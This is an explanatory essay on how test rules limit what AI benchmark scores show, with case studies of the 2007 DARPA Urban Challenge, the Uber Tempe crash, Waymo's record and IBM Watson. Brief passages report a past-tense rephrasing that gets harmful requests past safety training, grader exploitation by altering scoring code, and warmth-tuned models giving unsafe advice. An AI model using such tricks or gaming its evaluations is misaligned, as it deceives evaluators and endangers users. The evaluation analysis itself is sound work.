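# AI benchmark scores and real-world performance: what test rules leave out

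## How a test's rules determine what its score means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A competition is an event with a similar purpose, in which entrants face the same challenge under the same rules and the organisers rank them against each other or against human champions. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers consult them, and legislators have begun to rely on them. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by the risk they pose to society at large. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes much of the recent progress in AI to large-scale experiments and benchmark performance, with explanatory theory lagging behind. Without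 a theory that predicts how a system will behave on a new kind of input, people often have no better evidence than a test score.

A test's rules determine what its score is evidence of. Admitted cases are those the rules include and score. Excluded cases occur in real use, but the rules leave them out. Coverage is the share of real-use cases that are admitted. Test conditions are everything else the rules fix: the information supplied, time, tools, opponents, users and budget.

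The British driving test is a familiar example. According to the government's guide for candidates, *What happens during the test*, a learner drives for around 40 minutes in various road and traffic conditions, "but not on motorways". Motorways are therefore an excluded case, although drivers may use them as soon as they pass. Some other situations come up only by chance. *Car driving test*, the guidance for examiners, lists overtaking and level crossings among the things a candidate does "where the opportunity arises". The 40-minute length and the examiner giving directions from the next seat are test conditions. Coverage is harder to determine, because it depends as much on the driving a person later does as on the test. Among people with the same licence, coverage is close to complete for someone who drives only around a market town and may be half for someone who commutes by motorway.

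### From a score to accuracy in use

Write c for coverage, a_in for a system's accuracy on admitted cases and a_out for its accuracy on excluded ones. Then:

real-use accuracy = c × a_in + (1 − c) × a_out

Suppose the test covers 80% of real cases (c = 0.80), the system gets 95% of the included cases right (a_in = 0.95), and it would get 40% of the excluded ones right (a_out = 0.40). The published score would be 0.95, but the system's accuracy in use would be 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.76 + 0.08 = 0.84.

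Usually nobody knows a_out, because the rules excluded those cases from the test. It could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so real-use accuracy could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.96. The width of that range is 1 − c, here 0.20, regardless of the score. Adding ten thousand more questions of the admitted kind would make the estimate of a_in more precise but would not narrow the range.

Statisticians can generalise from a benchmark's questions to similar ones, but that is a different problem from predicting real-world performance. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often treat as one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty, and two models can differ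 significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is a better estimate of a_in, but it still covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark.

Whether the range matters depends on the decision. In the example above, a buyer who needs 75% accuracy can go ahead because even the worst case is above 75%, but a buyer who needs 90% doesn't have enough information to decide. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) generalizes this by defining a benchmark as complete for a decision when the same action would be appropriate for every system that could have produced the recorded evidence. Rankings can also depend on the excluded cases. If a rival scores 0.90 on the admitted cases against the first system's 0.95, it trails by 0.04 after weighting by coverage, but it performs better in actual use if it is more than 20 percentage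 points better on the excluded cases.

The formula overstates what the evaluator knows, because it assumes that c is known and that admitted cases look the same in use as they did in the test. For conversation, c may have no defensible value. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that what a user types next may depend on the user's choices, the model's earlier replies, the interface and the workflow, so past conversations alone cannot determine the distribution of future ones.

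Rare exclusions matter more for tasks with many steps than for single cases. Such tasks are typical for an agent, an AI model that works through a series of steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Suppose a test excludes a kind of step that makes up 1% of all steps. If these steps occur independently, the chance that a 100-step task contains none of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The chance is higher if they cluster. Under independence, the test therefore covers 99% of steps but only about 37% of 100-step tasks. An agent that never fails on an ordinary step and handles half of the excluded ones would finish only about 61% of these tasks. An excluded step can be mundane. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites a finding that a website's pop-up advertisement could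 derail an agent's entire task.

### What rules do to a score, and why

Leaving out cases is the plainest way for rules to shape a score, but there are others:

- Rules can leave out cases, as when the organisers of the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars, built city traffic without pedestrians.
- They can supply information that the world does not. A multiple-choice question hands over the right answer along with some wrong ones, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models can pick it out by shortcuts. Software benchmarks tend to spare the agent the incomplete information that comes with real projects.
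- They can remove users or opponents. A fixed list of questions stays the same whatever the system has just replied, and nobody on the other side misunderstands, changes their mind or fights back.
- They can score a stand-in for the goal. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) has a name for this, "proxy displacement": people treat a convenient metric as a valid measure of something complex without evidence that it is one. Exam questions in medicine are a common case. As the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) puts it, passing an exam is only a small part of what doctors do.
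- They can cap the budget, in time, money or computation.

Unlike the other rules, a budget cap can make a score too low. Many current models improve when they have more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues show that one model's results on mathematics and science questions rose substantially as its computing budget grew. A tight limit on how much text a model may produce can therefore hide an ability that a user with a larger budget would get. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), if a benchmark explicitly measures one combination of model, software and budget, the problem with a limit is in applying the result to other settings. If the benchmark is supposed to show what the model can do at all, the limit distorts the measurement itself.

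Test designers often have good reasons for their exclusions. Safety is an obvious one with cars, and it also applies to language models, because testing for certain dangerous capabilities might mean prompting a model to do some of the work of weapons development. Another reason is fairness. nidirect's *About the practical test for cars*, the Northern Irish guide, describes test routes as being as uniform as possible, with a range of typical conditions, which helps to make candidates comparable but leaves less room for untypical roads. Designers may also leave out tasks that a computer cannot mark or that cost too much to test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of evaluation, but says they are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

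Even researchers who study the validity of benchmarks exclude some tests for practical reasons. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) left out benchmarks that needed human graders, to automate the scoring, and benchmarks with more than one conversational turn, to save computation. These decisions were sensible for a study that ran 53 models, but they still limited what its scores cover, so readers need to know about them.

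Two other faults can inflate a score and need separate treatment. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers appear in a system's training data, which lets the system do well on the test's cases from memory. Exploiting a grader means getting credit through a loophole, for instance by altering the scoring code. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for NIST, Hamin and Edelman count this as cheating whenever it violates the evaluator's intent.

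### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists faced these problems long before AI researchers did, because they also had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term "validity" for how sound an inference from a score is, and three kinds of validity matter here.

Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the ability people say it measures. External validity concerns whether a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. Predictive validity concerns whether test scores correlate with a later outcome, such as how well a system does its job after release.

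Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate the differences with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Suppose a system solves olympiad problems accurately. The claim that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook concerns external validity, and it is fairly modest because the two kinds of problem draw on related techniques. If someone claims instead that the system reasons like a human expert, the issue is construct validity, which depends on whether olympiad problems test all the components of reasoning and nothing else. They hardly test common sense and adaptability, so this claim needs far more support than the first, though both rest on the same score. Validity therefore belongs to a claim together with its evidence, and a benchmark that fails to measure "reasoning" may still be a good measure of something narrower.

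Low coverage threatens external validity because a_in doesn't measure performance on the excluded cases. If construct validity fails, the system may have achieved its a_in through some skill other than the one the test is meant to measure, and the score is then misleading even for the cases inside the test.

A test can have predictive validity even when its scores can't be taken at face value. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) analyses a competition for AI agents. On one track, teams' rankings on public tasks correlated with their rankings on private ones, but the average private score was 11.3 points lower. The public rankings could have been of some use in choosing between those agents, though anyone expecting the public scores in practice would have been disappointed.

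### How well existing benchmarks do

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on construct validity. It is a systematic review of benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The team began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened those for relevance, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept 445, each of which presented a new or substantially changed benchmark.

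Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were for terms whose meaning researchers dispute. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 81.3% of cases, scoring relied at least partly on exact matching against a reference answer. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it should. Just under a third compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

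The figures on sampling are the most directly relevant to coverage. In 12.3% of cases, the benchmark's makers used only convenience sampling, meaning they drew their questions from datasets that happened to be at hand, and another 27.0% did so for part of the material. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses the questions inherits that restriction, even if its makers never decided to exclude harder arithmetic. A high score on it would not predict performance on larger numbers, where the reviewers noted that language models struggled.

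The percentages call for some caution. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also does not cover benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, or anything published after 2024. And a test may be valid even if the article describing it offers no evidence of validity.

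Desai and colleagues examined benchmark results instead of documentation. They ran their 53 models on 56 benchmarks, ranked the models on each, and checked how closely the rankings agreed. Two benchmarks for the same ability should rank models similarly, and more similarly than two benchmarks for different abilities. But benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge often agreed about as closely with benchmarks for other capabilities as with those for the same one. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a benchmark of social bias, even matched those on reasoning benchmarks better than those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report with a new commercial model. Weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a benchmark is flawed, since two teams may use a word like "bias" for different things and each measure its own version properly. Even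 then, a buyer who reads only the label would not know which version was measured.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of tests before release to reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. They attribute the gap partly to outdated, contaminated or narrow tests, and partly to automated testing in controlled settings, which often overestimates usefulness. In one study they cite, language models adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. In another, putting a harmful request into the past tense could get it past a model's safety training, a variation that is easy to test for once someone has thought of it.

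The evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* ends before December 2025, and newer systems have surpassed its capability figures. Its argument about testing depends less on those figures, because a stronger model raises a_in without showing what the test left out. Bengio and colleagues also describe attempts to close the gap between scores and real-world performance by changing the tests, including benchmarks built on economically valuable tasks and real remote work.

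## The 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge: city driving without pedestrians

On 3 November 2007, eleven driverless vehicles raced through the streets of a former air base in Victorville, California. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Defense Department, organised the race to speed up work on self-driving military vehicles. Its two earlier races had crossed open desert, with no moving obstacles on the course. The best vehicle covered 7.4 of the 142 miles in 2004, and five vehicles finished in 2005. The third race, the Urban Challenge, added traffic. In *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*, Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009), who built the winning car, write that the vehicles had to obey traffic rules, merge, park and take their turn at intersections, at speeds of up to 30 mph.

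DARPA reported that 89 teams applied, 35 competed in eight days of qualifying tests at the base, and 11 reached the final. On one qualifying course, the vehicles had to merge into and out of a tight loop of human-driven traffic. Another course ran 2.8 winding miles past parked cars and other obstacles, and a third combined four-way stops with blocked roads. According to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), 150 DARPA officials judged the driving against the California Driver Handbook.

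The teams had a good deal of help. Each received a digital map with GPS coordinates for the roads, lanes and parking spaces of the final course. DARPA dates the handover to 1 November, while *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why it Happened*, by Fletcher, Teller and colleagues from the MIT and Cornell teams, puts it 24 hours before the race. Teams received the list of checkpoints to visit only five minutes before the start. A chase car followed each robot, and the chase car's driver could pause the robot by radio or, in an extreme case, kill its engine.

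Urmson and colleagues report that the traffic included fifty human-driven vehicles, but DARPA mentions thirty Ford Tauruses with professional drivers. The figure of fifty probably counts every vehicle on the road, since thirty Fords, eleven robots and eleven chase cars add up to 52, which fits DARPA's total of "over 50 vehicles".

Six vehicles finished the course, though those from Cornell, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania each needed some human intervention. Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe from Carnegie Mellon University and its industrial partners, won by about 19 minutes over Stanford's Junior, and Virginia Tech's Odin came third. Junior crossed the line a minute before Boss but had started earlier, and the judges weighed driving style as well as time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared*. Boss's software twice wrongly detected traffic blocking an empty lane,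 and the resulting U-turns added two miles to its route.

### What the course left out

Urmson and colleagues, whose team won the race, wrote that it included only some of what drivers meet every day, with "no pedestrians, no traffic lights, no adversarial drivers, and no bumper-to-bumper traffic". The cars also had nobody in the driver's seat, so the teams did not have to work out how a person and a car would share control.

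The race had no pedestrians largely because it was held on a closed base, where the only road users were the ones DARPA put there. It put professional drivers there, in cars with safety cages. DARPA's scoring criteria matched this. A blog post from before the race, *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007), reproduces some of the headings. Those under "basic traffic" include precedence at intersections, following distance and queueing, all of which concern other vehicles. John Leonard of the MIT team told MIT News that DARPA had chosen to emphasise traffic for safety reasons. (The same article mentions traffic lights on the course, but Urmson and colleagues, whose car drove it, are the better authority on that.) The decision is hard to fault, since people on foot would have been in danger among eleven experimental vehicles, one of which, a 12-ton truck, nearly hit a building.

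The race included a large share of the manoeuvres in city driving, such as keeping to a lane or turning across traffic. But it left out pedestrians and traffic lights, which a taxi in a city centre meets on practically every trip, so it covered almost none of those trips from start to finish.

People at the race generally understood that it differed from real city driving. Tony Tether, DARPA's director, said it had dispelled the idea that a self-driving car was impossible to build. William Whittaker, who led the winning team, wanted the next race to go through the Rockies in snow, rain and fog. Sebastian Thrun of Stanford wanted cars that could react to sudden and unexpected events. MIT Technology Review reported a consensus that fully autonomous consumer cars were at least a decade away.

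### Cars built for the course

Teams could also build software that relied on the exclusions. Boss, for instance, kept a list of moving obstacles and discarded any reading too far from a road. To predict an obstacle's position more than a moment ahead, the software assumed that the obstacle would follow the road network. Both shortcuts suit cars, which stay on roads and mostly in lanes, but not a person about to step off a pavement.

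The software in MIT's car, a Land Rover called Talos, originally used an object's size and distance from a lane to classify it as a vehicle or not. This produced many false positives in cluttered surroundings. On one test run, the software also briefly lost track of a car at an intersection, gave it a new identity when it reappeared, and treated it as a later arrival, so Talos went out of turn. After that, the team stopped classifying vehicles and sorted objects into moving and static, which was much easier.

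Talos sensed its surroundings mainly with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. As the car drove, its lasers hit more of a wall or barrier, and the object's apparent centre shifted as though it had moved. To suppress these false alarms, the team programmed the software to treat anything slower than 3 metres per second (about 6.7 mph) as static. Talos marked a no-go area ahead of moving objects but made no forecast for static ones.

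A person walks at roughly 1.4 metres per second, less than half the threshold, so Talos's lidar tracker would have classed almost anyone on foot with walls and parked cars. The team set the threshold because of sensor noise, and Fletcher and colleagues do not connect it with the absence of pedestrians. Still, it is hard to imagine a team accepting it for a race that included people on foot. On the DARPA course, the threshold caused problems with slow cars instead.

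### The collision between Talos and Skynet

About four and a half hours into the race, Talos hit Skynet, Cornell's Chevrolet Tahoe, at a junction. Fletcher and colleagues reconstructed the accident from both cars' logs:

1. Skynet reached the junction first and began a sharp turn onto the main circuit. Its software had drawn the lane by joining DARPA's map points with straight lines, which left out part of the real lane, and concrete barriers took up much of the rest.
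2. Skynet's tracker matched some sensor readings to the wrong object and so registered an obstacle that did not exist. The car braked hard. The phantom vanished after about two seconds, but by then the planning software had declared the lane blocked, and Skynet reversed towards the stop line.
3. Talos came up behind and should have queued behind Skynet's chase car. A bug had made the lane about three metres too wide in Talos's map, so it squeezed past the chase car on the left and drove up to the stop line.
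4. Skynet had moved forward again, but small errors in its laser data once more left the planner without a usable path. To avoid an endless loop, Cornell had barred the software from reversing a second time at this stage, so the car waited in the junction.
5. Talos checked for traffic approaching from the left, found none, and set off around Skynet, which its software represented as a cluster of static objects.
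6. Skynet's planner found a path at that moment, and the car started forward at about 1.5 metres per second. The planner disregarded Talos, which was outside the lane as Skynet's software had drawn it.
7. Talos turned right, across the front of Skynet, to line up with its lane. Skynet was moving at half the threshold speed and still counted as static. Talos's planner ran out of safe paths 0.55 seconds before contact, and DARPA's pause signal came 0.15 seconds later, too late to prevent it.

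Both cars suffered minor scrapes and went on to finish. Fletcher and colleagues write that Talos would have given way if Skynet had been moving faster than 3 metres per second, as it had given way to Odin half an hour earlier. For the same reason, Talos had already collided with Caroline, a German team's car, some three hours into the race. Caroline was creeping towards Talos, whose software also took it for a stationary object.

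The crash was partly a result of how the teams had tuned their cars for the qualifying test. To pass the course with heavy traffic, a car had to get into its lane quickly, before anything came the other way, so the teams tuned their cars to do that. The road at the crash site was one-way, so Talos could have taken a wider path without meeting oncoming traffic, but its software still gave priority to getting inside the lane.

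The chase cars also helped keep the number of collisions low. Fletcher and colleagues list two collisions and five close calls between robots. In three of the close calls, DARPA paused at least one of the cars. One pause stopped a robot before it hit a stationary competitor while changing lanes, a situation its software did not handle. Fletcher and colleagues are right that the robots got through many similar situations unaided, but the collision count also reflects interventions by supervisors, whom an ordinary street does not have.

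### Why pedestrians are harder to predict than cars

In Washington Technology's *Pedal to the metal*, written after the race, Chris Urmson, who directed technology for the winning team, explained how pedestrians differ from cars. He said that cars can go only where their wheels point and "can't leap sideways", while a person in the road, such as the American football player Emmitt Smith, "can go anywhere".

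Pedestrians are harder for a planner to forecast than cars. A car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres in a second, but it can only reach a narrow area ahead of it, and the lane usually narrows that area further. Someone walking covers only about a metre and a half, but can go in any direction and can stop or turn back within a step. That may be far enough to take them from the kerb into the path of a car. Their speed and position give little warning, because a person waiting to cross and a person waiting for a friend may look the same in laser data.

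Human drivers get round this partly by reading intentions. Urmson said that drivers in dense traffic use eye contact and gestures to negotiate lane changes, and that this kind of social interaction was hard for a machine. During the race, DARPA's traffic drivers were unnerved at having no one to make eye contact with, so they began watching the robots' front wheels for clues. One chase-car driver, allowing for what a paused Skynet might do next, mounted the kerb to get past it even though there was room on the road. Talos's software made no such allowance for anything it classed as static.

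### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was fitted with a driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was developing. The Urban Challenge had no pedestrians, and the investigators of this crash documented, almost moment by moment, what handling one requires of a driving system. The crash was not an effect of the race or its rules, since Uber's system was built a decade later by an organisation that was not behind any of the systems in the race.

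The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 44 mph at that point, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
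|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

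Each change of label did more harm than the label itself, because the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. A continuous record would have made her steady movement from left to right easy to see. Without one, the software predicted her path from how objects of that type normally behave. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along it and that unknown objects would stay put, so none of these predictions had her crossing the road.

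The NTSB found that the design of Uber's system "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", though its more detailed description qualifies this. The software gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only if it continuously recognised them as pedestrians, which it failed to do.

At 1.2 seconds the software recognised an emergency, and a second design decision took effect. Uber had built in a one-second delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the system checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the system's braking limits. In such cases, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually instead of applying maximum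 braking.

Those limits were 7 metres per second squared for deceleration and 5 metres per second cubed for the rate at which it could build up. By a rough calculation, stopping from 44 mph within these limits takes about 41 metres, which the car would cover in about 2.1 seconds at that speed. The sensors had provided more than twice that much warning, but the system lacked a correct prediction.

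The operator was supposed to act as the backup to the driving system. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The agency said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its poor oversight of its operators, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

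Other evidence in the report suggests that the technology of the time could have handled the situation. Uber's system switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's system was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with that braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

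Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Those trips gave plenty of evidence about what usually happens on the road, but much less about how the software handles someone crossing it at night with a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

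### Waymo's record on public roads

The best evidence that driverless cars can cope with pedestrians comes from Waymo, which runs a taxi service without human drivers in several US cities. Its cars encounter whatever happens on public roads, as often as it naturally happens, so their record shows how the system handles cases that a test's designers removed, at least within the service area. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

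Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its rate of crashes in which anyone was hurt is 0.67 per million miles, 82% lower than the human rate of 3.77. Its rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths is 95% lower. Waymo had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, where the human rate would have produced 93, and 9 involving cyclists, where it would have produced 65. Among the types of injury crash, rear-end crashes had the smallest significant reduction, at 48%.

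These are Waymo's own calculations, but other people can check them. The crash counts come from reports that federal rules require the company to file, Waymo publishes the data, and the method has been peer-reviewed. Police records miss an estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate falls to about 2.6 per million miles. Waymo still has an advantage, but it shrinks from 82% to about 74%, and for pedestrians from 93% to about 89%.

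A stronger criticism is that the figures cover only some kinds of driving. Waymo offers rides only in places it has already mapped in detail, an advantage the Urban Challenge teams also had. The comparison excludes freeways, where the company says it has too few miles, and covers cities with little or no snow. It also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Remote staff can give the cars extra information in confusing situations, so the figures reflect how the cars perform with that support. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it the right standard for judging whether Waymo makes the streets safer than they are now, but a lenient one for judging whether it drives as well as a careful person.

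None of this undoes the result for pedestrians, who are as much a part of surface streets in these cities as cars are. But the figures might not hold in a snowbound town or on an unmapped road. Waymo argues that its crash rates would not be so low if its cars could not deal with the challenging situations people meet in a lifetime of driving. That is convincing for common situations, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked car. But a hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles would have appeared about three times in the whole record, so the cars could handle it badly every time without much effect on the average.

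### How many miles it takes to say anything about deaths

Fatal crashes are rare, which makes them the hardest outcome to learn about by driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate how far a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

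Let F be the human death rate per mile and n the number of miles. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, and deaths occurred independently, the chance of a clean record over n miles would be:

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn)

To rule out luck at the 95% level, this chance must be no more than 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, Fn has to be about 3, so n = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles.

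Waymo's 271.3 million miles are within 4 million of that total, but the threshold applies only to a record with no deaths. With one death, the same reasoning requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 580 million. Waymo groups fatal crashes with serious injuries and doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant one. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it mixes rural highways with city streets. If human drivers on the kinds of roads Waymo uses have half as many deaths per mile as the national rate, the required distances double.

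By the same calculation, Waymo has already driven enough to draw conclusions about serious injuries. Where Waymo operates, human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury or fatal crashes per million miles, about twenty times the national death rate. A fleet with no such crashes would need only about 14 million miles to pass the same test. Waymo has had a few, but it has driven nineteen times that far.

Both calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver. Waymo's total combines many versions of its software and hardware, with recent versions contributing most of the miles. Pooling versions is common in vehicle safety research, and it is necessary here because each version alone has too few miles for the statistics. But the software changes faster than evidence about deaths accumulates, so a new version's safety record is based on miles driven by earlier versions.

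## IBM Watson: from Jeopardy! to cancer treatment

In 2011, IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two of the greatest champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Lohr (2021) writes in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* that IBM ran an advertisement the next day about applying Watson to the "rich, varied language of health care, finance, law and academia", while Watson's lead scientist was urging caution inside the company. In 2012, two leading American cancer hospitals began working with IBM on systems to advise doctors about treatment.

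The Urban Challenge left out things that drivers meet on almost every trip, whereas Watson's contest was much closer to the ordinary game. The problem was that people drew too many conclusions from the result about Watson's abilities beyond quizzes.

### The game and its two exclusions

In Jeopardy!, three contestants face a board of thirty clues, in six categories of five. Each clue is a statement, and the contestant has to supply the question it answers. When the host finishes reading, a light comes on and the first player to press a buzzer may respond. A correct response adds the clue's dollar value to the player's total, and a wrong one subtracts it and lets the others try. On a few special clues, a player must bet money and respond, even if unsure.

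IBM and the show's producers agreed to drop two kinds of clue, both described in *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010). Audiovisual clues require a contestant to look at or listen to something, for example to name the aircraft in a picture of a B-52 bomber. Special-instruction clues make sense only after the host has explained them aloud. In a category called "Decode the Postal Codes", the host explains that each clue is a word made of two state abbreviations, so "Vain" stands for Virginia and Indiana.

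The game still included plenty of awkward material. Puzzle clues ask for things like rhymes or overlapping phrases. They make up only 2–3% of all clues, but they tend to fill a whole category, and missing all five clues in it can lose a game. IBM therefore wrote special procedures for them. One example, from Prager, Brown and Chu-Carroll's *Special Questions and techniques*, asks for the star of *Jerry Maguire* who automatically maintains your vehicle's speed. The answer, "Tom Cruise control", is unlikely to appear in any reference work, so the software had to solve the two halves separately and join them.

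The exclusions were public and easy to understand, and IBM's claims about health care didn't depend on Watson recognising bombers. Three ordinary features of the quiz matter more for those claims: professional writers compose the clues, each clue contains what a player needs to solve it, and the producers know the right answer in advance.

### Answering only when confident

Watson also selected which clues to try to answer. For each clue, it searched a stored library of text, without access to the web, and generated several hundred candidate answers. More than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence for them. Watson then estimated how likely its best candidate was to be right and used that estimate to decide whether to press the buzzer.

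Ferrucci and colleagues measure this by precision, the share of attempted questions that the system answers correctly, and percent answered, the share of all questions that it attempts. Raising the confidence threshold usually increases precision and reduces percent answered.

They illustrate the trade-off with two imaginary systems, each of which would get 40 out of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. The first system has perfect confidence estimates, so it ranks the 40 questions it can answer correctly above the rest. If it attempts only its top 50, it gets 40 right and 10 wrong, for a precision of 40 ÷ 50 = 80%. The second system's confidence estimates are worthless, so any 50 questions it attempts will include about 20 that it gets right, and its precision stays at about 40%. The whole difference comes from how well each system chooses which questions to skip, but a reader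 who saw only the two precision figures might conclude that the first system could answer twice as many questions correctly.

Skipping is sensible in Jeopardy!. If a clue is worth v dollars and an answer has probability p of being right, the average gain from answering is:

p × v − (1 − p) × v = (2p − 1) × v

Ignoring rivals, a Jeopardy! contestant expects to gain by answering only if p, the probability of being right, is above one half, and loses no money by staying silent. In a hospital, someone still has to treat the patients whose cases the system skips. Precision is therefore a fair measure of the system only if a competent doctor takes over those cases.

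Ferrucci and colleagues analysed nearly 2,000 past games to see what Watson had to beat. Winners typically answered 40–50% of the clues and got 85–95% of those right. Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62% on average and got 92% of those right. By 2010, Watson got about 85% right when it answered 70% of clues. The comparison somewhat favours Watson, because the human figures count only clues on which the winner beat two rivals to the buzzer, and Watson had no rivals in its tests.

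If Watson answered 70% of clues with 85% precision, it would get about 60 in every 100 clues right. When it had to answer every clue, its accuracy was a little over 67%, which implies that it would have got only about a quarter to a third of the skipped clues right. Unlike in most tests, the designers could make the system answer the cases that the headline figure left out and measure its performance on them.

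These figures come from more than 2,000 clues that the developers held back for testing, and they are better evidence of Watson's ability than the televised match. Ferrucci and colleagues warn that one or two games are too few to be statistically meaningful, since a single large bet can decide a game.

### Moving the system to other questions

IBM also tried the technology on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research evaluation with more simply worded factual questions. In 2008 the system got more than 50% of Jeopardy! clues right but only about 35% of TREC questions. IBM and Carnegie Mellon University then added components from two older systems and used TREC questions to retrain the part that ranks answers. Accuracy on TREC rose above 60%, higher than either older system had achieved. When IBM repeated the experiment in 2010 with an improved system, adaptation raised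 TREC accuracy from 51% to 67%, almost the same as its Jeopardy! accuracy.

The underlying method carried over to a second kind of question, and selecting and fitting the new components in 2008 took only a few weeks. This is evidence that Watson could do more than play one game. But the adaptation needed training questions with known correct answers, which both TREC and Jeopardy! have. For many cancer patients, no study has settled which treatment is best, so nobody can supply such answers. Ferrucci and colleagues didn't claim to have solved that problem. They wrote that the Jeopardy! challenge didn't address every aspect of question answering, and mentioned medicine as one of several fields to which they had begun adapting the system.

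### The MD Anderson project

The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston was one of IBM's first medical partners. MD Anderson (2013) announced a prototype called the Oncology Expert Advisor as part of a "mission to eradicate cancer". It was meant to help doctors draw on the hospital's patient records and research databases.

MD Anderson put its Watson project on hold in late 2016. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* puts the cost at more than $62.1 million. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* reports that about $39 million went to IBM and the rest to the consultants PwC, and that the system was not in clinical use and had not been piloted outside MD Anderson.

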